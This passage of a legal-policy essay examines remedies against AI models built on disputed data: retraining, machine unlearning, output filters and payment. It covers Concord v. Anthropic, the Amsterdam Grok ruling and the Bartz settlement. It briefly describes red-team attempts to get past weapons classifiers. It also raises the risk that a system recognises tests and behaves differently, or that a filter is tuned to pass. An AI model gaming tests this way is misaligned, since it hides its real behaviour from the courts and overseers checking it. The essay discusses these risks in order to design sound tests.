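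The federal commissioner nevertheless considered the complaint "conditionally resolved" (Dufresne, 2026, *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada*). Part of the reason, according to the full report published by OIPC Alberta (2026), one of the provincial offices, was that OpenAI had decided to retire both models and had trained their successors with new privacy safeguards. In effect, OpenAI had retrained without an order. Developers replace their main models so often that a regulator can get much of what it wants by setting conditions for the next one. Until the old model is replaced, people whose data is in it have to rely on the blocklist.

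US copyright owners have been cautious about asking for retraining. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers asked a court to stop Anthropic from training future models on their lyrics, but said they did not want it to retrain existing ones. The judge still refused a preliminary injunction in March 2025. Li's *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims* explains that one reason was the publishers' failure to specify how many songs the order would cover or how Anthropic could identify them. An order to remove data from a model would face the same problem, because a developer can only remove works it can identify.

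### Retraining from scratch as the reference

To retrain from scratch, a developer removes the disputed records from its training data and trains a new model from random weights. It then has to repeat the later stages that turn the raw model into a product, such as further training on example conversations and safety testing. The disputed records cannot have influenced the new weights, and nobody needs to understand the weights to know this. Researchers therefore judge other methods by how closely their results match those of retraining.

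But the new model is free of the data's influence only if the list of records to remove is complete. A popular novel may appear on hundreds of websites, and the list must include every copy. Developers also train models on text generated by earlier models. If one of those earlier models was trained on the novel, some of the novel's influence can return through the generated text, even after the developer has deleted every copy of the book.

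The main objection is the cost of training, which has risen since GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost about $490 million. In an earlier study, Epoch AI's Ben Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that it would pass $1 billion by 2027. No developer could spend that much each time one person asked for erasure, so CNIL's suggestion to handle requests in batches is very important.

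The cost of removal also acts as a deterrent. In the earlier example, a licence cost L = $10 million, the penalty was F = $5 million and the chance of detection was p = ½. If a company that gets caught has to remove the data but can keep the model, it loses the cost of removal, R, instead of the model's value. Taking the data without a licence is then cheaper whenever

p(F + R) < L.

Taking the data has an expected cost of $41.5 million if the company would have to remove it by retraining at $78 million, the estimate for GPT-4, so the licence is the better choice. The expected cost falls to $2.55 million if an unlearning method can remove the data's influence for $100,000, and the company is then better off taking the data. As unlearning gets cheaper, regulators have to rely more on fines. European regulators are better able to do this than the FTC, because the GDPR allows fines of up to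 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, even for a first offence.

### The definition of unlearning

Training involves chance, so a developer that trains twice on the same data gets two different models. It therefore makes no sense to require an unlearned model to have the same weights as "the" retrained model. Researchers instead compare probabilities. In the usual definition, which Guo and colleagues helped establish in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2020), unlearning succeeds if

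P[U(A(D), D, S) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D \ S) ∈ T] + δ

for every T, and if the same inequality holds with the two probabilities swapped.

- D is the full training data, S is the set of disputed records, and D \ S is what remains without them.
- A is the training procedure. A(D) is the original model, and A(D \ S) is a model retrained from scratch.
- U is the unlearning procedure, which turns the original model into a new one and may use the data to do so.
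- T is any set of possible models, such as all models that complete a particular sentence from the novel word for word. The symbol ∈ means "is in".
- P is the probability over all the random choices in training and unlearning.
- ε (epsilon) limits how far apart the two probabilities can be as a ratio, with e ≈ 2.718.
- δ (delta) is a small extra allowance for cases in which the ratio fails.

Suppose that 2% of retrained models would complete the sentence, because they have seen similar ones elsewhere. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, unlearning may produce such a model at most 1.105 × 2% + 0.1% ≈ 2.3% of the time. With ε = 5, the limit is almost 300%, so the guarantee doesn't restrict how often unlearning produces a model that completes the sentence. A developer's claim to have "(ε, δ)-unlearned" a book therefore means little without the two numbers. If both are zero, unlearning is exact, and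 it produces models with the same distribution as retraining does.

The definition concerns records, but a person who invokes the right to erasure usually cares about facts. If a newspaper article and a forum post both give someone's address and S includes only the post, a perfectly unlearned model may still state the address. For a claim under Article 17, S would have to include all the training data about that person.

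The form of the inequality comes from differential privacy, a method that adds random noise during training so that no single record can affect the model much. A model trained this way nearly meets the definition before anyone asks for removal. The protection weakens as requests accumulate, because ε is k times as large for k records. The noise also makes models worse. Google reported that VaultGemma, a small language model it trained with differential privacy in 2025, performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

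### Training in separate shards

Exact unlearning is possible without full retraining if the developer prepares for it. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. The developer divides the data at random into equal parts, called shards, and trains a separate model on each. During training, the developer adds each shard's data in slices and saves the model's weights before each new slice. To answer a question, the developer runs all the models and combines their answers, for example by majority vote.

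To remove a record, the developer finds the shard that contains it, restores the weights saved before training on the slice with that record, and retrains from there without it. The models trained on other shards didn't use the record, so they can stay as they are. The result is statistically identical to retraining the same sharded system without the record (ε = δ = 0). This guarantee doesn't mean the system performs as well as one large model trained on all the data.

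With 20 shards, removing one record means retraining at most one shard, or 5% of the whole. The saving shrinks quickly if the records are scattered. The chance that a given shard contains none of 20 randomly placed records is (19/20)^20 ≈ 0.36, so the number of shards the developer must retrain is on average

20 × (1 − 0.36) ≈ 13.

That is about 64% of the work of full retraining. With 100 records, the developer would almost always have to retrain all 20 shards. Batching helps here too, because handling 20 requests separately would mean 20 shard retrainings, as much work as retraining the entire system.

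A developer can reduce the number of shards an order affects by deciding in advance which records belong together. If the developer puts all of one publisher's books in the same shard, an order in favour of that publisher affects one shard, however many books the order covers. Copies of the books from other websites would still end up in other shards.

Bourtoule and colleagues removed records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a simple dataset of shopping records, but only 1.36 times as fast on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The method is much less attractive for large language models. Each of the 20 models would learn from only 5% of the text and so be far weaker, and the developer would have to run all 20 for every answer.

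### Changing the weights of an existing model

Most research on language models looks for ways to change weights that already exist, which is what a court would need for a model already in service. The most direct approach is to run training backwards. To forget the passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, the program makes "people" less likely after "There are few", and it continues ordinary training on other text so that the model doesn't lose its general abilities. In each step, the new weights are

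w + η(∇L(S) − λ∇L(R)).

Here w stands for the current weights and η is the step size. L(S) is the model's prediction error on the passages to forget, and L(R) is its error on a sample of text to keep. ∇ gives the direction in which changing the weights increases an error fastest, and λ sets how much the retained text counts.

The developer doesn't know when to stop. A model that had never seen the novel would still give "people" some probability, because the phrase is normal English, but only retraining would reveal how much. Stopping too early leaves the passage in the model, while going too far makes the model produce nonsense or avoid the passage so consistently that it reveals what the developer removed. Negative preference optimization, a refinement by Zhang and colleagues (2024), weakens the pushes as a passage becomes less likely, so the model deteriorates more slowly. Neither version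 comes with an (ε, δ) guarantee.

Another approach is to estimate what a record contributed and subtract it. This works perfectly for the formula that predicted sales from advertising, because its prediction error has a simple bowl shape. Guo and colleagues extended the idea to other simple models, with a proven guarantee, by calculating an approximate correction and adding enough random noise during training to hide what the correction missed. A neural network's error has no such simple shape, so the proof doesn't carry over. CNIL considers these techniques, known as influence functions, promising, but it also considers that developers generally cannot yet identify everything a model has memorised about a particular person.

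Developers can also edit a model's internal representations, the long lists of numbers that the network computes between reading a text and producing an answer. "The WMDP Benchmark," a 2024 paper on testing for dangerous knowledge, introduced one such method. It changes weights near a chosen middle layer so that text on an unwanted topic produces numbers close to a fixed random pattern, while other text produces nearly the same numbers as before. Later layers then receive little usable information about the unwanted topic. This method has no (ε, δ) guarantee either, and it targets a topic rather than a set of records, so it suits hazardous knowledge better than a claim about one author's books.

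For all these methods except the one for simple models, a developer can offer only test results as evidence that the data's influence is gone.

### Keeping data outside the weights

A developer can avoid much of the problem by never training on data it may have to remove. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches a separate collection of documents when a user asks a question and gives the model the relevant passages with the question. If the developer deletes a document from the collection, the system can no longer retrieve it. CNIL accepts that people can exercise their rights over data in such a collection in the ordinary way, and notes that they must turn to whoever added the data, who may not be the model's developer.

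Deleting a document from a store kept outside the model's weights removes its influence as reliably as deleting it from a database, provided that the developer never trained the model on the same document and that no copies remain in logs or backups. A news archive or a set of patient records can be kept in such a store, but the text that a model learns grammar and general knowledge from cannot, because that knowledge has to be in the weights. A court could therefore require this design for some of the data in a developer's next model, but the design would not help remove a book from an existing model.

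Even a separate store can retain traces of deleted data. Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, tested this on the memory an assistant builds up during a conversation. The assistant was based on Google's open-weight Gemma 3 model and stored the conversation as lists of numbers. Ramesh recorded which lists came from which exchange. To delete an exchange, the system ignored its lists and recalculated how much weight to give the others.

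The result matched an independent recalculation from the surviving entries to within about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ on a standard measure, well inside the permitted 10⁻⁶. But an attacker could still tell some edited memories from memories that had never contained the deleted exchange. The model had already read that exchange when it computed the later entries, so they could carry some of its influence. For example, if a user mentions buying a fourth bicycle and later asks the assistant to forget it, the system can delete the entries for that message, but the entries it stored afterwards may still reflect a user with four bicycles.

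The test was small, with only eight records in the main experiment, and the same settings worked less well on a smaller and a larger version of Gemma. A companion paper, *What a Deletion Certificate Covers, and Where It Expires* (Ramesh, 2026), excludes deletion from a model's weights from the guarantee. Rebuilding the memory from the conversation without the deleted exchange would remove the remaining influence, but would require processing the rest of the conversation again. An order to delete data from such a memory should therefore specify whether the developer must rebuild everything computed afterwards or only delete the entries.

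## The case for controlling what the model outputs

Some orders restrict what a service may produce without requiring changes to the model's weights. Supporters of these orders argue that a model does no harm while it is merely stored. A songwriter is harmed when a chatbot gives a user the lyrics, and a person in a photograph is harmed when an image tool produces a fake nude from it. Supporters conclude that a court should name the outputs it forbids and let the developer decide how to prevent them.

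An order that limits a model's outputs doesn't require the judge to understand the weights, and the developer can switch to a better method later without going back to court. Courts and regulators have long treated pollution in much the same way, limiting the smoke that leaves the chimney and letting the factory choose between a scrubber and cleaner coal. US rules also require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail the acts it requires or forbids. An output order fits that requirement better than an order to remove works from the model, because "do not display these 500 lyrics" describes an act, as an order not to publish a book does.

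The argument for controlling outputs depends on the premise that the harm occurs when the model produces them. If a publisher objects that the developer should have bought a licence before training, the alleged harm came before any output, and no filter can remedy it.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, partly targeted output when it set conditions in April 2023 for ChatGPT's return after a temporary block. Most of the conditions concerned OpenAI's conduct. The company had to explain how it used personal data, give a different legal basis for training, let people object, and check users' ages. But OpenAI also had to let people correct false information that ChatGPT produced about them, or have it erased if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI said it could not yet correct such errors and offered erasure. ChatGPT was back in Italy by the end of the month, and none of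 the conditions required OpenAI to change the model's weights.

### How the filters work

Text matching compares the model's response with a list of protected texts. A developer might store every run of eight consecutive words from each song and block any response that contains one. Shorter runs catch more copying but also more coincidences, since a love song and an unrelated letter can easily share four words. The method misses translations and loose paraphrases, and it can't distinguish a pirated lyric from a reviewer's lawful quotation. The developer also has to keep the lyrics, or fingerprints computed from them, to check responses against.

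A classifier is a separate and usually smaller model, trained on labelled examples of permitted and forbidden content. It reads the request, the response or both, and produces a score, say between 0 and 1. The service blocks everything above a threshold that the developer sets. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 blocks more violations but also more innocent requests. Because a classifier recognises a kind of content and not a fixed text, it suits an order about nude images, where nobody can list the forbidden pictures in advance. A new classifier allowed Anthropic's Fable 5 to return to service in July 2026.

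The developer can also train the model to refuse, using forbidden requests paired with refusals. This makes a refusal more likely after such a request, in the same way that earlier training made "people" more likely after "There are few". Refusal training changes the model's weights, while text matching and classifiers don't (a classifier has its own, separate weights). Anyone who copies the weights therefore copies the refusal training too, but not the filters, which stay on the developer's servers. However, a model that has learned to refuse a request for a lyric may still have the lyric in its weights.

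Developers usually combine all of these, and an order that names only the forbidden output leaves them free to do so.

### Song lyrics in Concord v. Anthropic

In October 2023, Concord, Universal and other music publishers sued Anthropic over song lyrics. They listed 500 songs and alleged that Anthropic had trained its model Claude on the lyrics without permission and that Claude reproduced them for users. Anthropic replied that it had always had guardrails against such output and that any past failure was a "bug", according to TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies*.

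The publishers asked for a preliminary injunction requiring Anthropic to keep its guardrails and to stop using their lyrics to train future models. At a hearing in November 2024, Judge Eumi Lee strongly recommended that the two sides agree on the guardrails, according to *Parties agree to stipulation Anthropic maintains “already implemented Guardrails”* (2024), a post on the AI lawsuit blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. They did so in December, and she signed the agreement on 2 January 2025.

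Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025) requires Anthropic to maintain the guardrails on its current models and to apply consistent ones to new models and products. Anthropic may change how the guardrails work as long as the changes "do not materially diminish the efficacy of the Guardrails". If the publishers find that Claude is still producing their lyrics, they can notify Anthropic in writing. Anthropic must investigate and state in detail when and how it will deal with the problem, or state plainly that it won't. The publishers can ask the court to step in quickly, and the court can enforce the agreement by any lawful means.

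This procedure is sensible, but it has a large gap because the agreement doesn't describe the guardrails or record how often they failed at the end of 2024. Publishers who want to prove that Anthropic has weakened the guardrails would first have to establish how well the guardrails used to work. Anthropic also doesn't have to test anything or report regularly, so the publishers have to find the failures themselves.

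The two sides also disagree about what the agreement means. The publishers said in a joint statement that Anthropic had "conceded the merits" of their claims about output, as Music Business Worldwide's *UMG's AI training injunction request shot down by judge in Anthropic lawsuit* reports. But the agreement rules out any admission of liability.

Judge Lee refused the other half of the injunction on 25 March 2025, partly because the publishers could not say how many songs it covered. She called the request "elusive and poorly defined", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Beats Publishers’ Injunction Bid in AI Music Suit* (2025). The order's reasoning concerns output as much as training, though Music Business Worldwide and other outlets treated the ruling as a defeat over training.

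The publishers cited damage to their reputations as evidence of irreparable harm. But their examples, which Sookman quotes from the order, were of Claude reproducing lyrics without crediting the songwriter, or mixing them with other text in ways the songwriter would never have licensed. The judge observed that these harms came from output, which the agreement had already dealt with. The publishers' witnesses called unlicensed training damaging without explaining what damage it did. She wrote that accepting their claim would imply an automatic right to an injunction in every copyright case.

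The publishers also argued that training on their lyrics would ruin the market for licences, but they could not name a deal they had lost or a licence they had renegotiated on worse terms. The judge found that websites that license lyrics don't compete with Claude. Li notes that the judge also said the publishers had not shown why damages would be inadequate even if their market did suffer. The judge also declined to protect a market for training licences while it remained unsettled whether developers need them.

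The publishers had given up their best evidence of urgent harm by settling the output question first. Barceló (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, concludes that early in a case, claimants may find it easier to get guardrails than a broad order to stop training. The judge found the evidence insufficient for an emergency remedy and left fair use undecided, so the ruling doesn't establish that training is harmless.

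In March 2026, the publishers asked Judge Lee to rule without a trial that Anthropic had infringed 499 songs, both by training on them and through Claude's output (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026). Anthropic filed its own motion in April, arguing that training on lyrics, along with billions of other works, is fair use. The publishers answered in August that Anthropic has no excuse for copying their lyrics if, as it says, it has no particular need for them (PayAuthors, *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics*, 2026).

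At a hearing in late October, Judge Lee called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. She does not appear to have ruled on the motions yet. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that in early November a judge dismissed claims over more than 20,000 songs, in what appears to be a separate suit by the publishers, but let the plaintiffs amend their complaint.

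PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) summarises Anthropic's position as that users, not the company, cause any lyrics to appear. If that is right, a court has less reason to hold the developer responsible for the model's outputs. In March 2025, Judge Lee had already dismissed the publishers' claims that Anthropic was liable for its users' infringements, partly because they had not identified any infringement by a user, but allowed them to amend the claims. A Dutch court has since taken a stricter view of the developer's responsibility, though under different law and on much more disturbing facts.

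### Undressed photographs and Grok

In late December 2025, the social media platform X began letting users edit posted photographs with Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI develops. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit organisation, estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children. X and xAI announced restrictions in January. Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that combats online abuse, considered them inadequate and went to court in Amsterdam.

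Both sides agreed that Grok should not produce such images, so the dispute was about whether the safeguards worked. On 9 March, three days before the hearing, Offlimits got Grok to turn a photograph of a real person into a sexualised video, without any check that the person had consented. The companies' lawyers had just denied in writing that this was possible. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) points out that the companies claimed to have made it impossible to generate images of child abuse while arguing that nobody can guarantee 100% compliance. The companies had to show that the safeguards were effective, and they had not done so.

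On 26 March 2026, the court ruled for Offlimits and banned xAI from producing or distributing images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, and from producing or distributing child sexual abuse material in the country. X may not offer Grok on its platform while Grok breaches either ban. Golunova (2026) reports in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* that the court held both companies must prevent unlawful images even though users write the requests. Both companies must also explain to Offlimits in writing how they have complied.

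The penalty is €100,000 a day for each defendant, according to Jahangir (2026) in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*. It is capped at €10 million, which PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non consensual nude images* (2026) also describes as a limit per company. A defendant would reach the cap after 100 days of violations, after which the penalty would give it no further reason to comply. Offlimits (2026) argues that the ban effectively applies worldwide because Grok doesn't check where the people in photographs live. It is unclear whether the companies have appealed or paid any penalty.

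The Amsterdam order follows the output view closely. It names the forbidden images and leaves the method to the companies, but sets no acceptable rate of failure. If the companies are right that no safeguard is perfect, the only certain way to comply is to turn off image editing.

A Minnesota statute raises the same problem. Effective 1 August 2026, it prohibits website operators, software developers and others from letting users make realistic images that show an intimate body part of an identifiable person when the original photo doesn't show it. The penalty is up to $500,000 per violation. xAI sued in July, arguing that the law restricts free speech. It also objected that the law doesn't protect companies that make a good-faith effort, according to Ortutay (2026).

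That objection has some force. Suppose that users in Minnesota make a million attempts a year to undress people in photos and that a very good filter fails once in 100,000. The company would commit ten violations and could owe $5 million. It might well prefer to withdraw the tool. MPR News (2026) reports that xAI told the court it would limit its services in the state, which would affect satire and animated family photographs. The state can reply that stopping what it called a "staggering amount" of abuse material matters more than losing a few photo edits.

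Judge Donovan Frank sided with the state on 4 September. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes passages in which he found that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State" and that xAI would have sued sooner if it had truly feared irreparable harm. xAI had waited almost three months after the law passed. By then, Grok had already changed in Minnesota, according to *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026).

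xAI's defeat lasted four weeks. On 2 October, a federal appeals court put the law on hold while xAI appeals, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, as Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) relays from CBS. It therefore tells other legislatures nothing about whether a law of this kind needs an exception for good-faith efforts.

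### How a court could test a filter

Offlimits needed only one video to disprove the claim that forbidden output was impossible. Any number of clean responses can only show that such output is probably rare.

How rare is a matter of simple probability. Let p be the chance that a request of the kind under test produces a forbidden output. If a tester makes n independent attempts, the chance that all of them come out clean is

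(1 − p)^n.

The tester then looks for the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n clean attempts, the tester can have 95% confidence that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n, because a higher rate would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. A thousand clean attempts therefore put the rate below about 0.3%, but a filter that missed 0.3% of Grok's 3 million images would still have let 9,000 through.

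The same formula tells a court how long a test has to be. Suppose that a filter fails once in 176 attempts on average, to borrow the number of prompts from *GEMA v. Suno*, the Munich case about generated music. A tester who makes 176 attempts will see at least one failure only about 63% of the time. To see one with 95% probability, the tester needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1/176) ≈ 526

attempts. That is about one for each of the 499 songs in *Concord*. If the publishers wanted the same assurance for each song separately, they would need 526 attempts per song, or about 262,000 in all. A program could make that many, provided that the developer allowed it to.

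A clean result covers only the kinds of request the tester sampled. Five hundred requests for a lyric by title provide very little evidence about how the model handles requests for a translation or a parody. They may count as fewer than 500 attempts, because the formula assumes that attempts are independent, and a filter that blocks one wording will probably block a slight variation of it. The result also covers only the version tested. If the developer replaces the model or adjusts a threshold the following week, somebody has to run the test again.

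A court that wanted a reliable test could have a neutral expert write the test requests and keep them from the developer, which could otherwise tune the filter to pass. The expert should also use ordinary accounts, so that the system can't recognise the test and behave differently, as Volkswagen's diesel cars were programmed to do when they ran cleaner during emissions tests. The order would also have to define a violation, including whether one line of a chorus counts, and set a permitted rate. Showing that a filter fails less than once in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure, or about 4,750 if the court allows one failure.

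Neither the *Concord* agreement nor, as far as anyone has reported, the Amsterdam order contains anything like this. Both rely on the claimant to find violations.

### How often filters fail and how much they block

The best published figures come from developers and concern weapons, not lyrics or photographs. In January 2025, Anthropic reported on classifiers that screen requests and responses for help with weapons of mass destruction. The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attempts to get around the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, but also made the model refuse an additional 0.38% of ordinary conversations. Anthropic then invited the public to try to get past a demonstration version, and four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels. In January 2026, the company reported on a newer version that refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic and cost far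 less to run.

Because forbidden requests are rare, a filter that wrongly refuses even 0.38% of permitted requests can block far more permitted requests than forbidden ones. Suppose 100 of a million requests are forbidden and the filter catches 95 of them. It also blocks 0.38% of the other 999,900, or about 3,800, so only one blocked request in 41 is forbidden. At 0.05%, the filter blocks about 500 permitted requests, and roughly one blocked request in six is forbidden. Over-blocking has fallen a great deal, but a developer that faces a fine for each violation and no penalty for wrongful refusals has an incentive to let it rise again. A court could limit this by also testing ordinary requests and setting a ceiling on how many the model may refuse.

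There seem to be no comparable rates for images, only evidence that safeguards fell short. In mid-January 2026, after X had announced its restrictions, the Guardian could still make videos of real women stripping to bikinis. Offlimits made its video almost two months later.

### The material behind the filter

One objection is that a filter hides the lyrics but leaves them in the model. The developer can switch the filter off, and so can anyone who steals the weights. The developer may also run the same weights elsewhere without it, as Anthropic did when it lifted some of Fable's safeguards for Mythos users.

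A US appeals court accepted a similar arrangement in the Google Books copyright case. Google kept complete scans of millions of books on its servers and showed searchers only short snippets. It permanently withheld one page in ten, along with one snippet on each remaining page. Researchers working for the authors who sued ran searches for weeks and never managed to view more than 16% of a book. In 2015 the court held that Google's use was fair, partly because these limits restricted how much of the text the public could get and because Google kept the scans secure.

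The comparison only partly helps developers. Google designed its limits for a fixed set of texts, so it could calculate exactly what a user might see. Nobody can list everything a language model might produce. A court that considers the weights themselves an unlawful copy would also have no reason to accept a filter, however well it worked.

If only the developer holds the weights, a court can answer much of the objection by making the order cover every product that uses them, including internal ones. The *Concord* agreement does part of this by extending the guardrails to future models and products.

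## The case for payment instead of an order against the model

If a novelist objects to the copying itself, a filter doesn't help her, and deleting or retraining the model could cost the developer thousands of times what she lost. People who favour payment would require the developer to compensate her but let it keep the model.

### Deletion out of proportion

Wilf-Townsend makes the fullest case that deletion can be grossly disproportionate. He calls the FTC's usual clause a "no bad bytes" rule because any amount of disputed data is enough to require deletion, even if the company didn't know it was breaking the law and the model no longer harms anyone.

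He accepts the rule for models like Everalbum's, which probably owed most of their value to the disputed data, but he is concerned about large language models. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The complete works of Shakespeare come to about 1.18 million tokens, or 0.000009% of that. If OpenAI had unlawfully used those works, or even a single 500-word blog post, the FTC's clause would cover the whole of GPT-4, including its ability to write software and translate documents.

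Investors would have little reason to fund a model that could be destroyed over one blog post, and the blogger could demand a settlement far above any loss. Wilf-Townsend adds that the name "algorithmic disgorgement" is misleading. In ordinary disgorgement, a wrongdoer gives up the net profit attributable to the wrong, and the claimant must offer evidence for at least a reasonable estimate of that profit, which the deletion clause does not require.

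Wilf-Townsend proposes that judges first estimate roughly how much the model is worth and what share of that value came from the unlawful data. John Irving's novel *The Cider House Rules*, for example, would clearly contribute only a small share of GPT-4's value, though nobody can say exactly how much. If the data account for most of the value, deletion is usually appropriate. Otherwise, the judge should consider whether the company knowingly broke the law, what hardship each side would suffer, and whether a narrower remedy would work.

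Wilf-Townsend's hardship comparison draws on disputes about buildings that extend onto a neighbour's land. Courts usually let the building stand if the intrusion is small, removal is expensive and the builder didn't know about it, though they may make the building's owner buy the strip of land. A developer that unknowingly trained on a few unlawful files bought from a data supplier is in a similar position. Courts are much less sympathetic to someone who builds across the boundary on purpose, and Wilf-Townsend would allow deletion against a developer that repeatedly and knowingly broke the law.

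One of his narrower remedies is a compulsory licence. The developer would pay a fee each time the model produced something close enough to the claimant's work. This would give the developer a reason to prevent such output, by whatever method it chose. But somebody would have to count the outputs and decide whether a text that matches 80% of the original is close enough.

The proportionality test has a weakness when there are many claimants. Half a million novels of 100,000 words each would make up only about 0.5% of GPT-4's training data. If judges considered each owner's claim separately, each share would look trivial, even if unlawful material made up half of the training data. Wilf-Townsend suggests class actions as the best solution.

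### The eBay test

US courts already use a test that often leads them to award money instead of an injunction. In 2003 a jury found that eBay had infringed a patent owned by MercExchange, a small company. The trial judge refused an injunction, but an appeals court held that a patent owner who wins should normally get one. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the Supreme Court rejected that presumption and held that patent owners must meet the usual four requirements for a permanent injunction: they have suffered irreparable injury, money would not adequately compensate them, the balance of hardships justifies the order, and the order would not harm the public interest.

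When the case returned to the trial court, the judge refused the injunction again, partly because MercExchange had been willing to license its patents. A company that licenses its patents has set a price for their use, and a court can order an infringer to pay that price.

According to Wilf-Townsend, courts apply the same four requirements when a copyright owner asks for the destruction of infringing articles. Publishers that license books for AI training would therefore struggle to show that damages are inadequate. The balance of hardships works against anyone whose work, such as a single book, is a tiny part of an expensive model, and the public interest may favour keeping a model that hospitals or businesses rely on. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote in a separate opinion in *eBay* that damages may well be enough when a patent covers a small component of a product and the patent's owner is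 using the threat of an injunction as leverage.

The test doesn't always favour payment. Without an injunction, a claimant whose work a model keeps reproducing would have to monitor the model and sue again for each new infringement, and courts have accepted that burden as a reason for an injunction. The FTC also doesn't have to prove irreparable injury.

### Matching the remedy to the harm

Lee (2025), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, argues that deletion often fails to address the harm at all. Lee separates two uses of deletion. When a company has collected training data illegally, deletion is meant to stop it from profiting. When the use of a model hurts people, deletion works more like a product recall.

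The Rite Aid order does not distinguish between models derived from shoppers' images and the model that harmed the shoppers. Lee points out that the harmful model may not be among those derived from the images, because Rite Aid had obtained its face-recognition system from another company.

Lee is also concerned that many companies may depend on one model. One company may collect the data, another train the model and a third build a product with it. Deleting the model can then ruin the third company's product while the first keeps the money it received for the data. The South Korean regulator largely avoided this problem in the Kakao Pay case by acting against both the sender of the data and the holder of the model.

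Lee wants courts to check that a remedy responds to the actual harm, trace its effects on everyone who relies on the model, and choose from a wider range of remedies. This approach favours money when the harm is a past loss that a court can price, though it isn't an argument for money in every case.

### The Bartz settlement

The largest payment so far is the $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and was due to face trial over the downloads in December 2025. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge's Approval* put the potential damages for seven million books at about $1 trillion. Anthropic said it was under "inordinate pressure" to settle, which suggests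 that damages, like an order against a model, can be disproportionate.

The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) gives the amount as about $3,000 for each of 482,460 listed works, before costs and fees. That is four times the usual statutory minimum of $750. By April 2026, rightsholders had claimed 91.3% of the works. The judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, cut the lawyers' fee from the $187.5 million they requested to $101.6 million.

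Anthropic must also destroy the files it downloaded from the two libraries and any copies made from them. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* gives the deadline as 30 days after final judgment and notes that Anthropic must certify the destruction in writing. Judge Martínez-Olguín entered final judgment on 20 July 2026, which would put the deadline at 19 August. But the company may keep files it has a legal duty to preserve. About 100 authors and publishers who left the settlement have joined separate lawsuits, so some of the files may be kept for years as evidence.

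The settlement doesn't require Anthropic to delete or change its models. One objector asked for their deletion, and the judge replied that this went beyond the settlement and the remedies available under it. She also cited Anthropic's statement that no part of either library was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. If that is true, there was little reason to delete those models. But the statement is Anthropic's own, and it doesn't cover models the company never released. The settlement is therefore weak evidence of what a developer would have to pay to keep a model trained on pirated books.

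The approval is final in the trial court, but several people appealed. Two groups of lawyers challenged only the fees, according to Mealey's *Firms Appeal Attorney Fee Portion Of $1.5B Copyright Settlement With Anthropic* (2026). Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports a third appeal, from a class member who objected to the size of the payments and the exclusion of books without a registered copyright. The outcome of that appeal is unclear.

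Payments have nonetheless started. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* a first instalment of $2,203.56 per work in the week of 23 November, about 70% of the total. The last $450 million was due in September 2027, but Anthropic's stock market listing made it payable within 30 days, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026).

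### What 0.01% of a model is worth

Suppose a developer spent $100 million on a model and trained it on 13 trillion tokens, about 0.01% of which came from 10,000 novels it had no right to use. The publishers would have licensed the novels for $1,000 each. A court could measure what the developer owes in at least three ways.

| Measure | Calculation | Total | Per novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro rata share of the cost | 0.01% × $100 million | $10,000 | $1 |
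| Licence fee | 10,000 × $1,000 | $10 million | $1,000 |
| Loss of the model | The whole cost | $100 million | $10,000 |

At the *Bartz* rate of about $3,000 per work, the developer would pay $30 million.

The pro rata share is too low to be a serious penalty, since a developer that bought the novels second-hand would have paid more. The share also depends on what amount the court divides, and would rise to $200,000 if the court divided the value of a model worth $2 billion. Dividing pro rata also assumes that all tokens are equally useful, although a model probably learns more from a well-edited novel than from the same amount of spam.

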